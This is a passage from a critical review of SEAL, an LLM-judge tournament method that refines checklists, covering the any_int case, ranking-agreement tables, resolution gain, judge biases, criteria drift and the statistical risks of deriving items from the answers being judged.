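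On the extended suite, GPT-4's share of solved problems fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% to 73.2%) but higher on the extended suite (67.1% to 63.4%). The original tests missed enough errors from the older models in that study to change which model looked better.

To build the suite, Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and some existing tests, and had it write about 30 new inputs. A program then made roughly 1,000 more by changing these slightly, such as by adding or subtracting 1 from a number. Each candidate's output had to match that of the reference solution. The researchers had rewritten and tested the reference solutions because they found defects in 18 of the original 164.

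The paper doesn't list the inputs for any_int, so it's unclear whether HumanEval+ would catch the function that checks only its first argument. The basic changes preserve a number's type, turning 4 into 3 or 5 but never into 4.0. A suitable test would probably have to start from an input that ChatGPT wrote with an integer first and a float later, and with one number equal to the sum of the other two. ChatGPT was given the reference solution, which checks all three arguments, so it may well have written such an input.

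Booleans are a harder problem for this method. If the suite includes any_int(True, 1, 2), the expected answer is whatever the rewritten reference solution returns, so one programmer's choice between isinstance and type() would decide which candidates fail. A test, like a checklist item, can therefore encode an arbitrary reading of the task. Liu and colleagues guard against this with "contracts", conditions that exclude inputs a function was never meant to handle, which they wrote for 83 of the 164 problems. A meta-judge could likewise leave booleans out of its checklist items.

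Their study also supports the idea of learning from observed failures, at least when a program can check the results. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept only enough of the new tests to catch every wrong answer that other models had given, then applied this small suite to GPT-4, whose answers had played no part in the selection. The suite averaged 13.8 tests per problem, including the original ones, and lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, most of the way to the 76.2% it got on the full suite. Failures seen in some models' code helped find bugs in another's. SEAL's meta-judge, by contrast, has no reference solution to confirm that what it has noticed is a failure.

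### What the case report leaves out

Chen and colleagues don't print any of the eight candidate functions, so readers cannot tell whether any candidate skipped an argument, or whether the candidates that failed the isinstance check had bugs or just used type(). The report also omits the exact wording of the new items, the code snippets that should accompany them, and the matches that led to them.

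The report gives no vote counts or confidence values for its claim of "decisive per-item verdicts". The claim also concerns only votes on items, and the report does not indicate whether the refinement changed the winner of any match. Chen and colleagues had all eight answers on file and could easily have checked whether the judge's verdicts were correct by running each answer on inputs such as 1, 2.5, 3.5.

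They don't explain why they chose this problem out of 162 either. The problem suits the method unusually well because its text states a requirement that the tests barely cover. On a simpler problem, such as returning the length of a string, strong models are likely to write nearly identical one-line answers, which would leave a meta-judge that must produce an item with little to base it on except style. Four new checks on one problem would also be unusual for SEAL, given how few extra calls it makes, though the four could be parts of a single item.

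If at least one candidate had the bug, the case shows that a meta-judge can turn an observed failure into a valid check that the benchmark's tests lack. It doesn't show how often that happens, and the mix of useful, redundant and questionable checks on any_int may not be typical. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of problems, with every refined item and all the code published so that other researchers could turn the items about behavior into tests and run them.

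## Ranking experiments with and without refinement

Chen and colleagues tested SEAL on 522 tasks from four benchmarks, including the HumanEval problems. The most informative comparison is with a similar tournament that keeps the seed checklist throughout. On all four benchmarks, SEAL's ranking was closer than this tournament's to the ranking from exhaustive pairwise judging. However, the difference on HumanEval is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and most of the difference on GSM8K comes from one model. The exhaustive ranking also uses the same judge and the seed checklist, so the results are better evidence of SEAL's efficiency than of its validity.

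### Seven ways to rank the same answers

The experiments used 162 programming problems from HumanEval, 150 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 110 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and 100 tasks from BFCL-v2, where a model must call the right software function with the right arguments. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues picked eight models from a public leaderboard and stored their answers. Every method graded the same stored answers, so differences between the rankings can't come from variation in the models' answers. GPT-5.5 was the judge in every experiment.

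The table gives each method's rank agreement (Spearman's ρ) with exhaustive pairwise judging, in which GPT-5.5 compares all 28 pairs on every task. The native metric is the benchmark's own score, such as the share of problems solved. Costs are estimates for all 162 HumanEval problems.

| Method | Calls per task | Cost | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BFCL-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native metric | 0 | – | 0.43 | −0.57 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
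| Listwise ranking | 1 | $6.74 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Separate marks | 8 | $17.10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Separate marks, fixed checklist | 8 | $25.46 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unrefined bracket | 8 | $47.62 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| SEAL | 11.9 | $58.67 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Exhaustive pairwise | 28 | $173.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The GSM8K figures for SEAL and listwise ranking appear to be swapped. The ranks in the paper's detailed leaderboards give 0.81 for SEAL and 0.83 for listwise ranking, and they match the reported GSM8K figures for the other methods. The difference is tiny, but it means that SEAL isn't the best of the cheaper methods on every benchmark, contrary to what Chen and colleagues claim. With the corrected figure, SEAL ties with separate marks on HumanEval and GSM8K, at more than three times the cost, though it did better on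 MMLU and BFCL-v2.

SEAL also chose the same top model as exhaustive judging on all four benchmarks. The unrefined bracket and separate marks each did so on all but GSM8K.

### Where refinement changed the ranking

With eight models, ρ = 1 − D/84, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Swapping two correctly placed neighbors adds 2 to D. The table shows D for both tournaments, calculated from the leaderboards.

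| Benchmark | D, unrefined bracket | D, SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 6 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 36 | 16 |
| MMLU | 6 | 0 |
| BFCL-v2 | 14 | 2 |

On HumanEval, the tournaments with and without refinement differ by one swap, between the bottom two models. SEAL and exhaustive judging both rank Claude Opus 4.7 seventh and Qwen3 Coder Plus eighth, while the unrefined bracket reverses them on scores of 0.432 and 0.437. Chen and colleagues ran SEAL four times on HumanEval, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.972 with one another and a minimum of 0.952. This corresponds to slightly more than one swap on average and two at worst. Repeating SEAL unchanged therefore alters the ranking about as much as removing refinement does.

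There is another reason to doubt that refinement caused this swap. If SEAL updates its checklist only between rounds, new items could have changed these two models' scores only through tasks where at least one of them reached the semi-finals.

On MMLU, the unrefined bracket placed GPT-5.4 nano second instead of fourth, which pushed two other models down a place each. SEAL reproduced the exhaustive order. The improvement was larger on BFCL-v2, from 14 to 2, but 8 of the original 14 come from the bottom three models, whose unrefined scores lie within 0.006 of one another. If the unrefined bracket had ordered those three correctly, its agreement would have been 0.93 instead of 0.83.

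The gap between the methods is largest on GSM8K, but perhaps also least reliable there. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first in the unrefined bracket and sixth in exhaustive judging, and this five-place difference contributes 25 to the total squared rank difference of 36. Without that model, agreement with exhaustive judging on the other seven would be 0.89 for the unrefined bracket and 0.96 for SEAL, shrinking the gap from 0.24 to 0.07.

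The unrefined scores of the top four models on GSM8K were 0.501, 0.500, 0.499 and 0.499. Under a standard Borda count, a model gains about 0.001 for each additional rival it beats on one of the 150 tasks, so a lead of 0.002 represents about two more such wins in the whole experiment. Reordering only these four models could move the unrefined bracket's agreement anywhere from 0.55 to 0.93. The order it produced gave 0.57, near the bottom of that range.

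SEAL separated the same four models somewhat better, with scores from 0.482 to 0.503, and moved o4-mini-high down to third. This may be a real benefit of refinement, but Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs of either tournament on GSM8K, and a second unrefined run could easily have ordered the four differently. The exhaustive ranking is also close at the top. Claude Sonnet 4 leads it by only 0.007, so SEAL's success in finding the top model on GSM8K depends on a narrow lead that a repeat might not reproduce.

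All four differences favor SEAL. If refinement had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 16. Some benefit is therefore plausible, but establishing its size would require repeated runs of both tournaments.

### What the extra calls paid for

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the meta-judge's refinement of the checklist. But SEAL also made 630 more calls than the unrefined bracket on HumanEval, some of them for the "local critique" in late matches. If the judge re-examines the answers in that step, it could correct mistakes without any new checklist items.

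A better control would keep the seed checklist and give the unrefined bracket the same number of extra calls. It could use the calls to repeat close matches with the two answers in the opposite order. If SEAL still agreed better with the reference, refinement would be the more likely cause. A version of SEAL with refinement but no local critique would also help separate the two effects, but Chen and colleagues report neither this version nor the control.

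When answers are marked separately, adding criteria can do harm. On HumanEval, giving the judge a fixed checklist lowered agreement from 0.95 to 0.10. It also squeezed the models' scores into a very narrow range, so tiny differences determined most of the order. On MMLU, the fixed checklist raised agreement from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Wider score gaps are not better rankings

Chen and colleagues measure a judging method's decisiveness by its "resolution gain". This is the average difference between two models' scores under the method, divided by the average difference under the benchmark's own metric. A value of 2 means the method spreads the models twice as far apart as the benchmark's own metric does.

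| Method | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BFCL-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined bracket | 1.77 | 9.87 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| SEAL | 2.10 | 10.50 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Listwise ranking | 9.84 | 28.64 | 3.52 | 1.83 |
| Exhaustive pairwise | 1.88 | 30.07 | 1.77 | 0.64 |

By these figures, refinement widened the spread on three benchmarks and left it unchanged on MMLU. The GSM8K increase is doubtful, though. Recalculating the spread from the leaderboard scores gives about 9.1 for SEAL, less than the unrefined bracket's 9.87, and about 10 for exhaustive judging instead of the published 30.07. The same calculation reproduces the published GSM8K figures for all the other methods. Based on the leaderboard scores, refinement slightly narrowed the spread on GSM8K while improving agreement.

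The large GSM8K values mostly reflect how close the native scores are. On the native metric, two models differ by an average of 0.007 on GSM8K, compared with 0.10 on BFCL-v2. SEAL's average gaps are similar on the two benchmarks, at 0.07 and 0.08, but its gain is about ten on GSM8K and below one on BFCL-v2.

A judge can also produce a wide spread without judging the answers well. If it sorted the models alphabetically by name on every task, the first model would always earn the maximum Borda score and the last would always earn zero. This judge would achieve a resolution gain of nearly 60 on GSM8K, about twice that of listwise ranking, while ignoring the answers. Any consistent preference spreads the averages, whether it is for correct reasoning, long explanations or a particular writing style.

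Listwise ranking, for example, had a much wider spread than SEAL on every benchmark, but it agreed clearly less with exhaustive judging on HumanEval and MMLU and slightly less on BFCL-v2. On BFCL-v2, SEAL separated the models less than the native metric did, yet its order agreed much better with the reference.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the spread doesn't measure validity. It also measures decisiveness imperfectly, because it describes average scores and not individual verdicts. A judge that broke every tie with a coin toss would decide every match, but the spread would barely change because the random wins would mostly cancel out over many tasks. The share of matches that end in a tie, with and without refinement, would measure decisiveness directly, but the paper doesn't report it. The any_int case is therefore the only evidence for the claim that refined items produce more decisive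 verdicts.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured ties when five judge models compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests that already had a human vote. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie unless the judge chose the same answer both times. For 500 of the contests, the judges repeated the procedure two more times.

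| Judge | Ties | Same result all three times | Rank agreement with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 87% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 85% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 94% | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 81% | 0.22 |

The judge with the fewest ties did not produce the ranking closest to the voters'. More ties did not indicate validity either, since GPT-6 Luna had the most ties and by far the lowest agreement. Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor result.

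Human votes measure preference, not correctness. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but did not test this. Opus may have been the better judge of quality and the worse predictor of votes. Still, a developer could not tell from the tie rate alone which judge to trust.

### A reference that can't reward new discoveries

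The exhaustive ranking compares every pair of models, so it avoids the main weakness of a knockout tournament. It is a reasonable standard for testing whether SEAL can get the same ranking from fewer comparisons, but GPT-5.5 produced it using only the seed checklist, so it is a poor standard for testing whether refined items make the judge more accurate.

Suppose GPT-5.5, using the seed checklist, misses that the faulty any_int function checks only its first argument, and judges it equal to a correct one. A refined item then leads GPT-5.5 to notice the bug, and SEAL ranks the faulty function lower. This ranking is correct but differs from the exhaustive one. If this happened on enough problems to change the overall order, SEAL's measured agreement with the exhaustive ranking would fall because its judgments had improved.

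This makes the observed increase in agreement harder to interpret. Refinement, or the local critique that accompanied it, brought SEAL closer to what the same judge decides without refined items. The most likely explanation is that the extra calls made the tournament less noisy, so seven matches came closer to the result of 28. Needing fewer matches would be useful, but it isn't evidence that the refined items covered qualities missing from the seed checklist.

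The reference ranking can contain the same mistakes as SEAL's. MMLU's answer key allows a rough check. By the native metric, MiniMax M2.7 answered 93.0% of questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Haiku 71.0%. Yet exhaustive judging ranked MiniMax last, just below Haiku, and SEAL, which agreed perfectly with the reference on MMLU, ranked them the same way.

One possible innocent explanation is that the two models were closer on the 110 questions that GPT-5.5 judged than their native scores suggest. Those scores seem to come from a larger set of questions, since several of them don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 110. But if both models answered nearly all of the judged questions correctly, the verdicts must have depended on something other than correctness, such as the principles of helpfulness and style. MMLU is a test of knowledge, so a ranking based on style wouldn't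 measure what its users usually want to know.

Something similar may have happened on GSM8K. All eight models answered at least 96% of the problems correctly, so most matches probably involved two correct answers. The judge had to choose between these on the soundness, completeness and clarity of the written reasoning. GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B shared the second-best native score, 0.973, but ranked seventh and eighth under exhaustive judging. They may well have explained their solutions less clearly, which would matter little to someone who only needs the correct answer.

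The leaderboards don't show a consistent preference for OpenAI's models, which is another possible source of agreement given that GPT-5.5 is the judge. OpenAI models took the top two places on HumanEval and first place on MMLU in both SEAL and exhaustive judging, but GPT-5 came last on BFCL-v2 and seventh on GSM8K. Han and Kim also found that such preferences vary. Compared with the human voters, Opus 5.5 favored Anthropic's chatbots and Haiku 4.5 rated them lower.

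### More independent tests

A judge from another company would give a more independent reference, though not a fully independent one. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of chatbots for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of these pairs and were wrong about the same one, so requiring both to agree didn't improve on using either alone. Requiring agreement did help when one of the judges was Luna, which reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Luna and Haiku agreed on eight pairs and were right on seven of them.

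Judges can also agree because they use the same criteria. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that LLM judges often rely on the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. When each judge in that study wrote its own scoring criteria, the average correlation between judges fell to about 0.24. SEAL and its reference share the judge model, the principles, the seed checklist and the judging prompt, so high agreement between them is much easier to achieve.

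The choice of models also affects agreement. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic evaluators with human rankings from Chatbot Arena. It used Kendall's correlation, which has the same range as Spearman's but is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. For one version of AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with an LLM judge, the correlation was 0.87 across all the models but 0.20 among pairs whose AlpacaEval scores differed by less than two points. The high overall figure came largely from easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

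SEAL's pools also contain easy comparisons, although Chen and colleagues chose them to be close. On BFCL-v2, the top five models have native scores from 0.817 to 0.867, and the other three from 0.653 to 0.716. Every method in the experiment put the same five models on top. A ranking that put those five on top but ordered the models within each group at random would average 0.71 agreement with the reference. The native metric also achieved 0.71, so that is a fairer baseline than zero. Against it, the unrefined bracket's 0.83 is less impressive, but SEAL's 0.98 is still well above it.

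Agreement between overall rankings can hide disagreement about individual answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites work on conversational systems in which system rankings matched perfectly but agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. For SEAL, each tournament match has a counterpart in the exhaustive comparison, with the same two answers and the same judge, so Chen and colleagues could have counted how often the verdicts matched and had people examine the verdicts that changed after refinement. That would have tested the refined items much more directly than a correlation between eight ranks.

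### Cost and stability

Chen and colleagues estimate that judging HumanEval with SEAL costs $58.67, assuming prices of $2 per million input tokens and $17 per million output tokens. That is about a third of the $173.79 for exhaustive judging and 23% more than the $47.62 for the unrefined bracket. The additional $11.05 corrected the order of the two lowest-ranked models. The price is modest if refinement is responsible for the larger improvements on the other benchmarks.

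SEAL uses fewer calls than exhaustive judging, but it may not save time. It must sort the answers and then run three rounds one after another, and refinement calls add to the wait. The 28 comparisons in exhaustive judging don't depend on one another, so with enough parallel capacity a developer could run them all at once, and exhaustive judging could finish first.

SEAL's rankings also changed little when Chen and colleagues used about half of the tasks. They drew 30 random samples from each of HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU and compared each sample's ranking with the ranking from all the tasks. The average correlation was between 0.95 and 0.98, the lowest was 0.90, and the top model was always the same. These figures somewhat overstate the stability because each sample is part of the full set it is compared with. Comparing two halves that share no tasks would be a harder test.

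Stable rankings may still be wrong, since a judge that always picked the answer on the left would be perfectly repeatable whatever the answers' quality. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 judge models assessed answers whose quality people had already labeled. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored one position. Qwen chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time.

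GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model than SEAL's judge, showed a milder bias in the same tests, choosing one position about 58% of the time. SEAL apparently doesn't repeat matches with the answers swapped, so the four repeated runs and the half-size samples might not reveal such a bias. If the software tended to put the same models on the left in both methods, the bias would increase SEAL's agreement with exhaustive judging.

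## Theoretical arguments for and against criteria taken from the answers being judged

The ranking experiments don't settle whether refined items make a judge more accurate. In theory they could, because people often recognize an important criterion only when they read real answers, and a checklist that lacks such criteria can't rank strong answers properly. But anyone who studies two answers can nearly always find some difference that seems to explain why one won, even if the verdict was arbitrary.

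### Criteria that people discover by reading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards change as they grade. In the study, nine practitioners who used language models at work evaluated a model's outputs for 100 tweets. The model's default task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities. Participants chose criteria, with suggestions from GPT-4, and marked outputs good or bad. A tool called EvalGen then picked the automatic checks that best matched their marks.

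Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," began to rethink a rule about hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes kept the # symbol and sometimes dropped it.

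A meta-judge also adds criteria after seeing new kinds of failure, so this part of the finding supports refinement. The reinterpretation is more ambiguous. Relaxing a rule because the model often breaks it may correct an unreasonable standard or excuse a common fault, and Shankar and colleagues had no independent measure of quality to tell which had happened. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs, which is a strong claim to base on nine people and sessions of about an hour.

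Two later studies also found that people's criteria change as they read answers. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people to write criteria for a hospital chatbot after reading 50 of its exchanges with patients. The participants easily spotted bad replies but struggled to say what was wrong with them. A meta-judge might help by turning a vague objection into an explicit check.

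In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) compared the criteria that people and language models wrote for tasks in nutrition or mathematics teaching. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five models wrote a first set from the task alone, then revised it after reading three outputs. The experts often added criteria to correct what they had read. When one output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, for example, a dietitian added a criterion banning both.

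The models' new criteria mostly described things the outputs already contained. After reading an output that multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, one model added a criterion that the response should identify this step. Human criteria drift is therefore weaker support for a meta-judge than it first appears, because people found faults in the outputs, while the models tended to turn the outputs' features into standards. However, these were 2024 models with minimal instructions, and they were not asked to explain why one answer had beaten another, so GPT-5.5 with SEAL's prompt may do better.

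Reading outputs also led the dietitians to consider whether an answer was easy to understand. They wrote no criteria about this beforehand and an average of 4.2 each afterwards. They may have recognized a real need or reacted to whatever stood out in those three outputs. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, and they advise having language models write criteria before seeing any outputs, the opposite of what SEAL does. Both teams appeal to teaching practice. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers revise their rubrics as they discover common errors, while Szymanski and colleagues cite the advice to write a rubric before reading students' work. Neither team tested which kind of criteria produces better judgments.

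Drift may also matter less when people compare answers than when they grade them one at a time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on fixed model versions. Absolute verdicts, such as calling both answers bad, drifted, but relative comparisons held steady. Shankar's participants gave absolute marks, while SEAL's judge compares pairs. However, the votes show how a crowd behaved over many months, and individual voters may still have discovered new criteria as they read.

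### When missing criteria matter most

Two mathematical results support adding criteria. Both concern training in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them against a checklist, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, of which the checklist contains only some. Each training step then changes the model in a slightly wrong direction. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training to reduce this error, for which they prove an upper limit:

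error ≤ K × (total weight of the missing criteria)

K depends on how strongly the model's answers respond to small changes in its parameters, not on the checklist. If the checklist lacks two criteria with weights 3 and 2, the limit is 5K, and adding the criterion with weight 3 lowers it to 2K.

The proof also contains a tighter limit, based on how much the missing part of the score varies between answers. On a single task, a missing criterion adds to this variation only if answers differ on it, and a meta-judge can find such criteria by comparing answers. The same reasoning applies to judging without training. If two answers tie on everything the checklist covers, the missing criteria alone determine which is better.

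However, Rezaei and colleagues assume that every item on the checklist is a true criterion with the right weight, and that the judge applies it without error. Their formula therefore has no term for spurious items. Repeating the proof with them gives a limit of K × (missing weight + spurious weight). A new item with weight 2 lowers this limit by 2K if it is genuine and raises it by 2K if it is spurious. If all new items have the same weight, adding them lowers the limit on average only when more than half are genuine.

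Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examine which scoring errors do the most damage. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger training. The average quality afterwards is

Q = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

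Here q(u) is the true quality of the answers that receive score u. The exponential makes high scores count far more than low ones. At β = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5. The table shows the formula's results when the judge reverses the order of some answers and scores the rest correctly.

| Answers in reverse order | Average quality, β = 0.1 | Average quality, β = 0.01 |
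|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Worst 10% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Best 10% | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Best 50% | 0.595 | 0.510 |

Mistakes among the worst answers hardly matter, because training makes those answers rare. At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best tenth of answers does about 8,100 times as much harm as reversing the order of the worst tenth. This is a good reason to concentrate refinement on strong answers, at least when the scores will guide training. It applies less to SEAL's results, because a swap at the bottom of a ranking lowers Spearman's correlation as much as one at the top.

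The theorem also requires that training reach its exact optimum and that the judge's scores stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, which rules out ties. Most importantly, the score must depend only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. A checklist that rewards an incidental feature breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the main risk of refinement. It also doesn't guarantee that a new item will improve the ranking of the best answers, and a bad item that scrambles their order would do more harm than one that causes errors elsewhere in the ranking.

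### A reason for any verdict

Suppose two functions are equally good but differ in five incidental ways, such as variable names and number of comments, and the judge picks a winner at random. If each difference is equally likely to favor either function, independently of the others, the chance that at least one favors the winner is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 31 in 32.

SEAL's meta-judge receives the result and must write a checklist item capturing the difference that "decided the match". It can nearly always find some difference, so the new item will make an arbitrary verdict look justified. If the other function had won, the meta-judge would have been just as likely to find a reason for that.

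Finding a plausible item is therefore very weak evidence that the verdict was right. Suppose half of all close verdicts reflect a real difference in quality and the other half are random. If the meta-judge finds an item for every verdict in the first group and for 31 in 32 of those in the second, 32 of every 63 items come from real differences. Finding an item then raises the probability that a verdict reflects a real difference from 50% to only 50.8%.

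The figure of 31 in 32 holds only if the differences are independent. Longer code often has more comments and more input checks, so five visible differences may amount to only two independent ones, which would lower the chance to 75%. On the other hand, a meta-judge can often argue a single difference either way, and when it can, that one difference is enough to justify any verdict. For example, it could describe a heavily commented function as well documented or as cluttered. In the hospital chatbot study, one participant wanted the bot to skip the small talk, while two others valued it as empathy. In Szymanski's study, a model's criteria called for an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out entirely.

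SEAL's rule that cosmetic differences count as a tie should prevent many arbitrary verdicts. Chen and colleagues don't report a tie rate, so it is unclear how well GPT-5.5 follows the rule. In Landesberg's experiments, GPT-5 rarely declared a tie when it compared answers directly, and some of its verdicts were wrong.

### A possible advantage for earlier winners

A knockout tournament may add a further distortion. This is an inference from SEAL's published prompts, and nobody has measured the effect.

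When a semi-final produces a new checklist item, its winner already satisfies that item, but the other finalist may not. Suppose the finalists are equally good, half of all candidates satisfy the item, and the item decides the final whenever only one finalist satisfies it. Half the time, the other finalist doesn't satisfy the item and loses. Otherwise, the final is a coin flip. The finalist whose semi-final produced the item therefore wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75%. More generally, if a share s of candidates satisfies the item, the probability is 1 − s/2, so the advantage is small when most candidates satisfy it.

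The advantage cancels out if the other semi-final also produced an item, because each finalist then satisfies the item from its own semi-final and both have the same chance of satisfying the other's.

| Which semi-finals produced an item | First finalist's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Both | 50% |
| Only the first finalist's | 75% |
| Only the second finalist's | 25% |

Cancelling requires at least two new items on the same task. SEAL's call counts suggest that it adds fewer than one per task on average, so an item it adds is probably often the only new one on its task.

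SEAL writes checklist items after close matches, which makes the imbalance worse. A finalist that barely won its semi-final may get an item that describes its own answer, while one that won easily gets none. If an easy win is a sign of a better answer, this favors the weaker finalist.

The cancellation also assumes that both semi-finals use the same checklist. If SEAL instead updated the checklist after each close match, the judge would use the first semi-final's item in the second semi-final. The second winner would satisfy that item with probability 75% instead of 50%, because the judge used it in choosing the winner. The first winner would still satisfy the second item only half the time. If the two matches produced items about different features, the second finalist would win 62.5% of the time.

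Even valid checklist items can unfairly favor one answer. Suppose a task requires sorting both lowercase letters and accents correctly, but one function handles only lowercase letters and another handles only accents. If only the first function's semi-final was close, the checklist will mention lowercase letters but not accents. The judge will then have a specific reason to prefer the first function, although each has one strength and one fault.

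These percentages are upper estimates, since a new item will not always decide a match. The distortion would also partly average out over many tasks if the favored features were random. SEAL's rankings agreed with exhaustive judging at least as well as the unrefined bracket's did on all four benchmarks. This suggests that any effect on the overall rankings was small, though the distortion could still have changed individual matches.

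Chen and colleagues could look for the effect in their existing verdicts. If candidates whose previous match produced an item won more often in SEAL than in the same pairings under exhaustive judging, that would be evidence of an advantage, though some of the advantage could be deserved. They could also rejudge some early matches with the final checklist. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly uses a set of control ideas to estimate how much human raters' standards changed between two rounds of rating.

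### Finding and testing an item on the same answers

Statisticians have long warned against choosing test questions because they fit a set of results and then using the same results to show that the questions work. The psychologist Edward Cureton demonstrated this error in his 1950 article *Validity, Reliability and Baloney*. He made up a test whose items were scored by chance and kept the items that happened to match a group of students' grades. The test then appeared to predict those same students' grades well.

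Dwork and colleagues discuss the general problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The usual statistical guarantees assume that analysts check each finding on fresh data. In practice, analysts may test many predictors on the same holdout, the data set aside for checking, and report only the best one. Some predictors will do well by luck, so the best result will tend to overstate how well that predictor performs. The paper proposes a reusable holdout, which permits repeated checks by limiting how much each one reveals about the data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes that analysts form hypotheses on one set of data by any method, then confirm them on a separate set before publication.

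SEAL's meta-judge works from a single pair of answers. Suppose there are 20 incidental features, each appearing in half of all answers. The chance that the winner has a particular feature and the loser lacks it is 1/4, so at least one of the 20 will separate the two answers this way 99.7% of the time. If the meta-judge instead had to find a feature that four better answers shared and four worse answers lacked, the chance would be 1/256 for each feature, and about 7.5% that at least one of the 20 would qualify. Comparing more answers before writing an item would therefore make accidental items much rarer.

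The any_int case is open to this objection because Chen and colleagues found that the refined checks were decisive on the same candidates whose failures had supposedly inspired them. Such checks would probably look decisive even if they were useless for other functions. During the tournament, the next match tests a new item on the answer it came from and a new opponent, so only one of the two answers is new. The ranking comparisons are less vulnerable because their reference comes from verdicts that don't use the refined items.

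A defender of SEAL could reply that its checklist doesn't need to work on other answers. Cureton's error concerns predictions about new people, while a tournament may only need to rank the eight functions it has. If one of them contains a bug that no other model would ever produce, a checklist item about that bug is still useful. This is a fair reply to the charge of overfitting, but not to the problem of arbitrary verdicts, which are no more correct for the original eight functions than for new ones. Benchmark users also usually want to know which model is better in general, not just which wrote the best stored answers.

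### How far SEAL's rules answer the objection

Cureton's items had no meaning, whereas a meta-judge can interpret the task and must follow rules. In SEAL, each new item must belong to a fixed principle and contain no invented requirements. These rules should exclude some incidental differences, and the table shows how much that could help. As before, it assumes that half of all close verdicts reflect real differences, which always yield an item, and that the other half are coin flips. It also assumes that the meta-judge may write no item when no permitted difference favors the winner.

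| Incidental differences the rules allow | Coin flips that yield an item | Items that reflect a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.9% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 75% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Items are good evidence only if the rules exclude nearly all incidental differences between answers. The fixed principles probably exclude few. The six principles for programming include efficiency and code quality, which could cover anything from a choice of loop to a variable name. However, the principles do limit the harm from such differences if only votes on principles count toward the result.

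The ban on invented requirements is stricter because the task's text limits what an item can require. But GPT-5.5 has to enforce the ban on itself, and the "uses isinstance" check on any_int raises doubt about whether it does so reliably.

SEAL's prompt also weakens its rules by requiring exactly one new item. If no permitted difference favors the winner, the meta-judge has to break either a rule or the required format. If it always writes an item, only 50% of its items in this example reflect real differences, however strict the rules are. The OnlineRubrics prompt avoids this problem by allowing an empty list when no meaningful new criteria are needed. It also asks for differences between two answers without naming a winner, so the model isn't writing criteria to justify a verdict it has already seen.

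Researchers could test how much the match result influences SEAL's meta-judge by running it twice on each close match, the second time with the winner and loser swapped. If both runs produced equally defensible items, neither item would be good evidence about which answer was better. A real bug should be harder to defend, as with the any_int function that checks only its first argument. The meta-judge would have to justify returning True for 1, 2.5 and 3.5 instead of False, and anyone could check that justification against the task.

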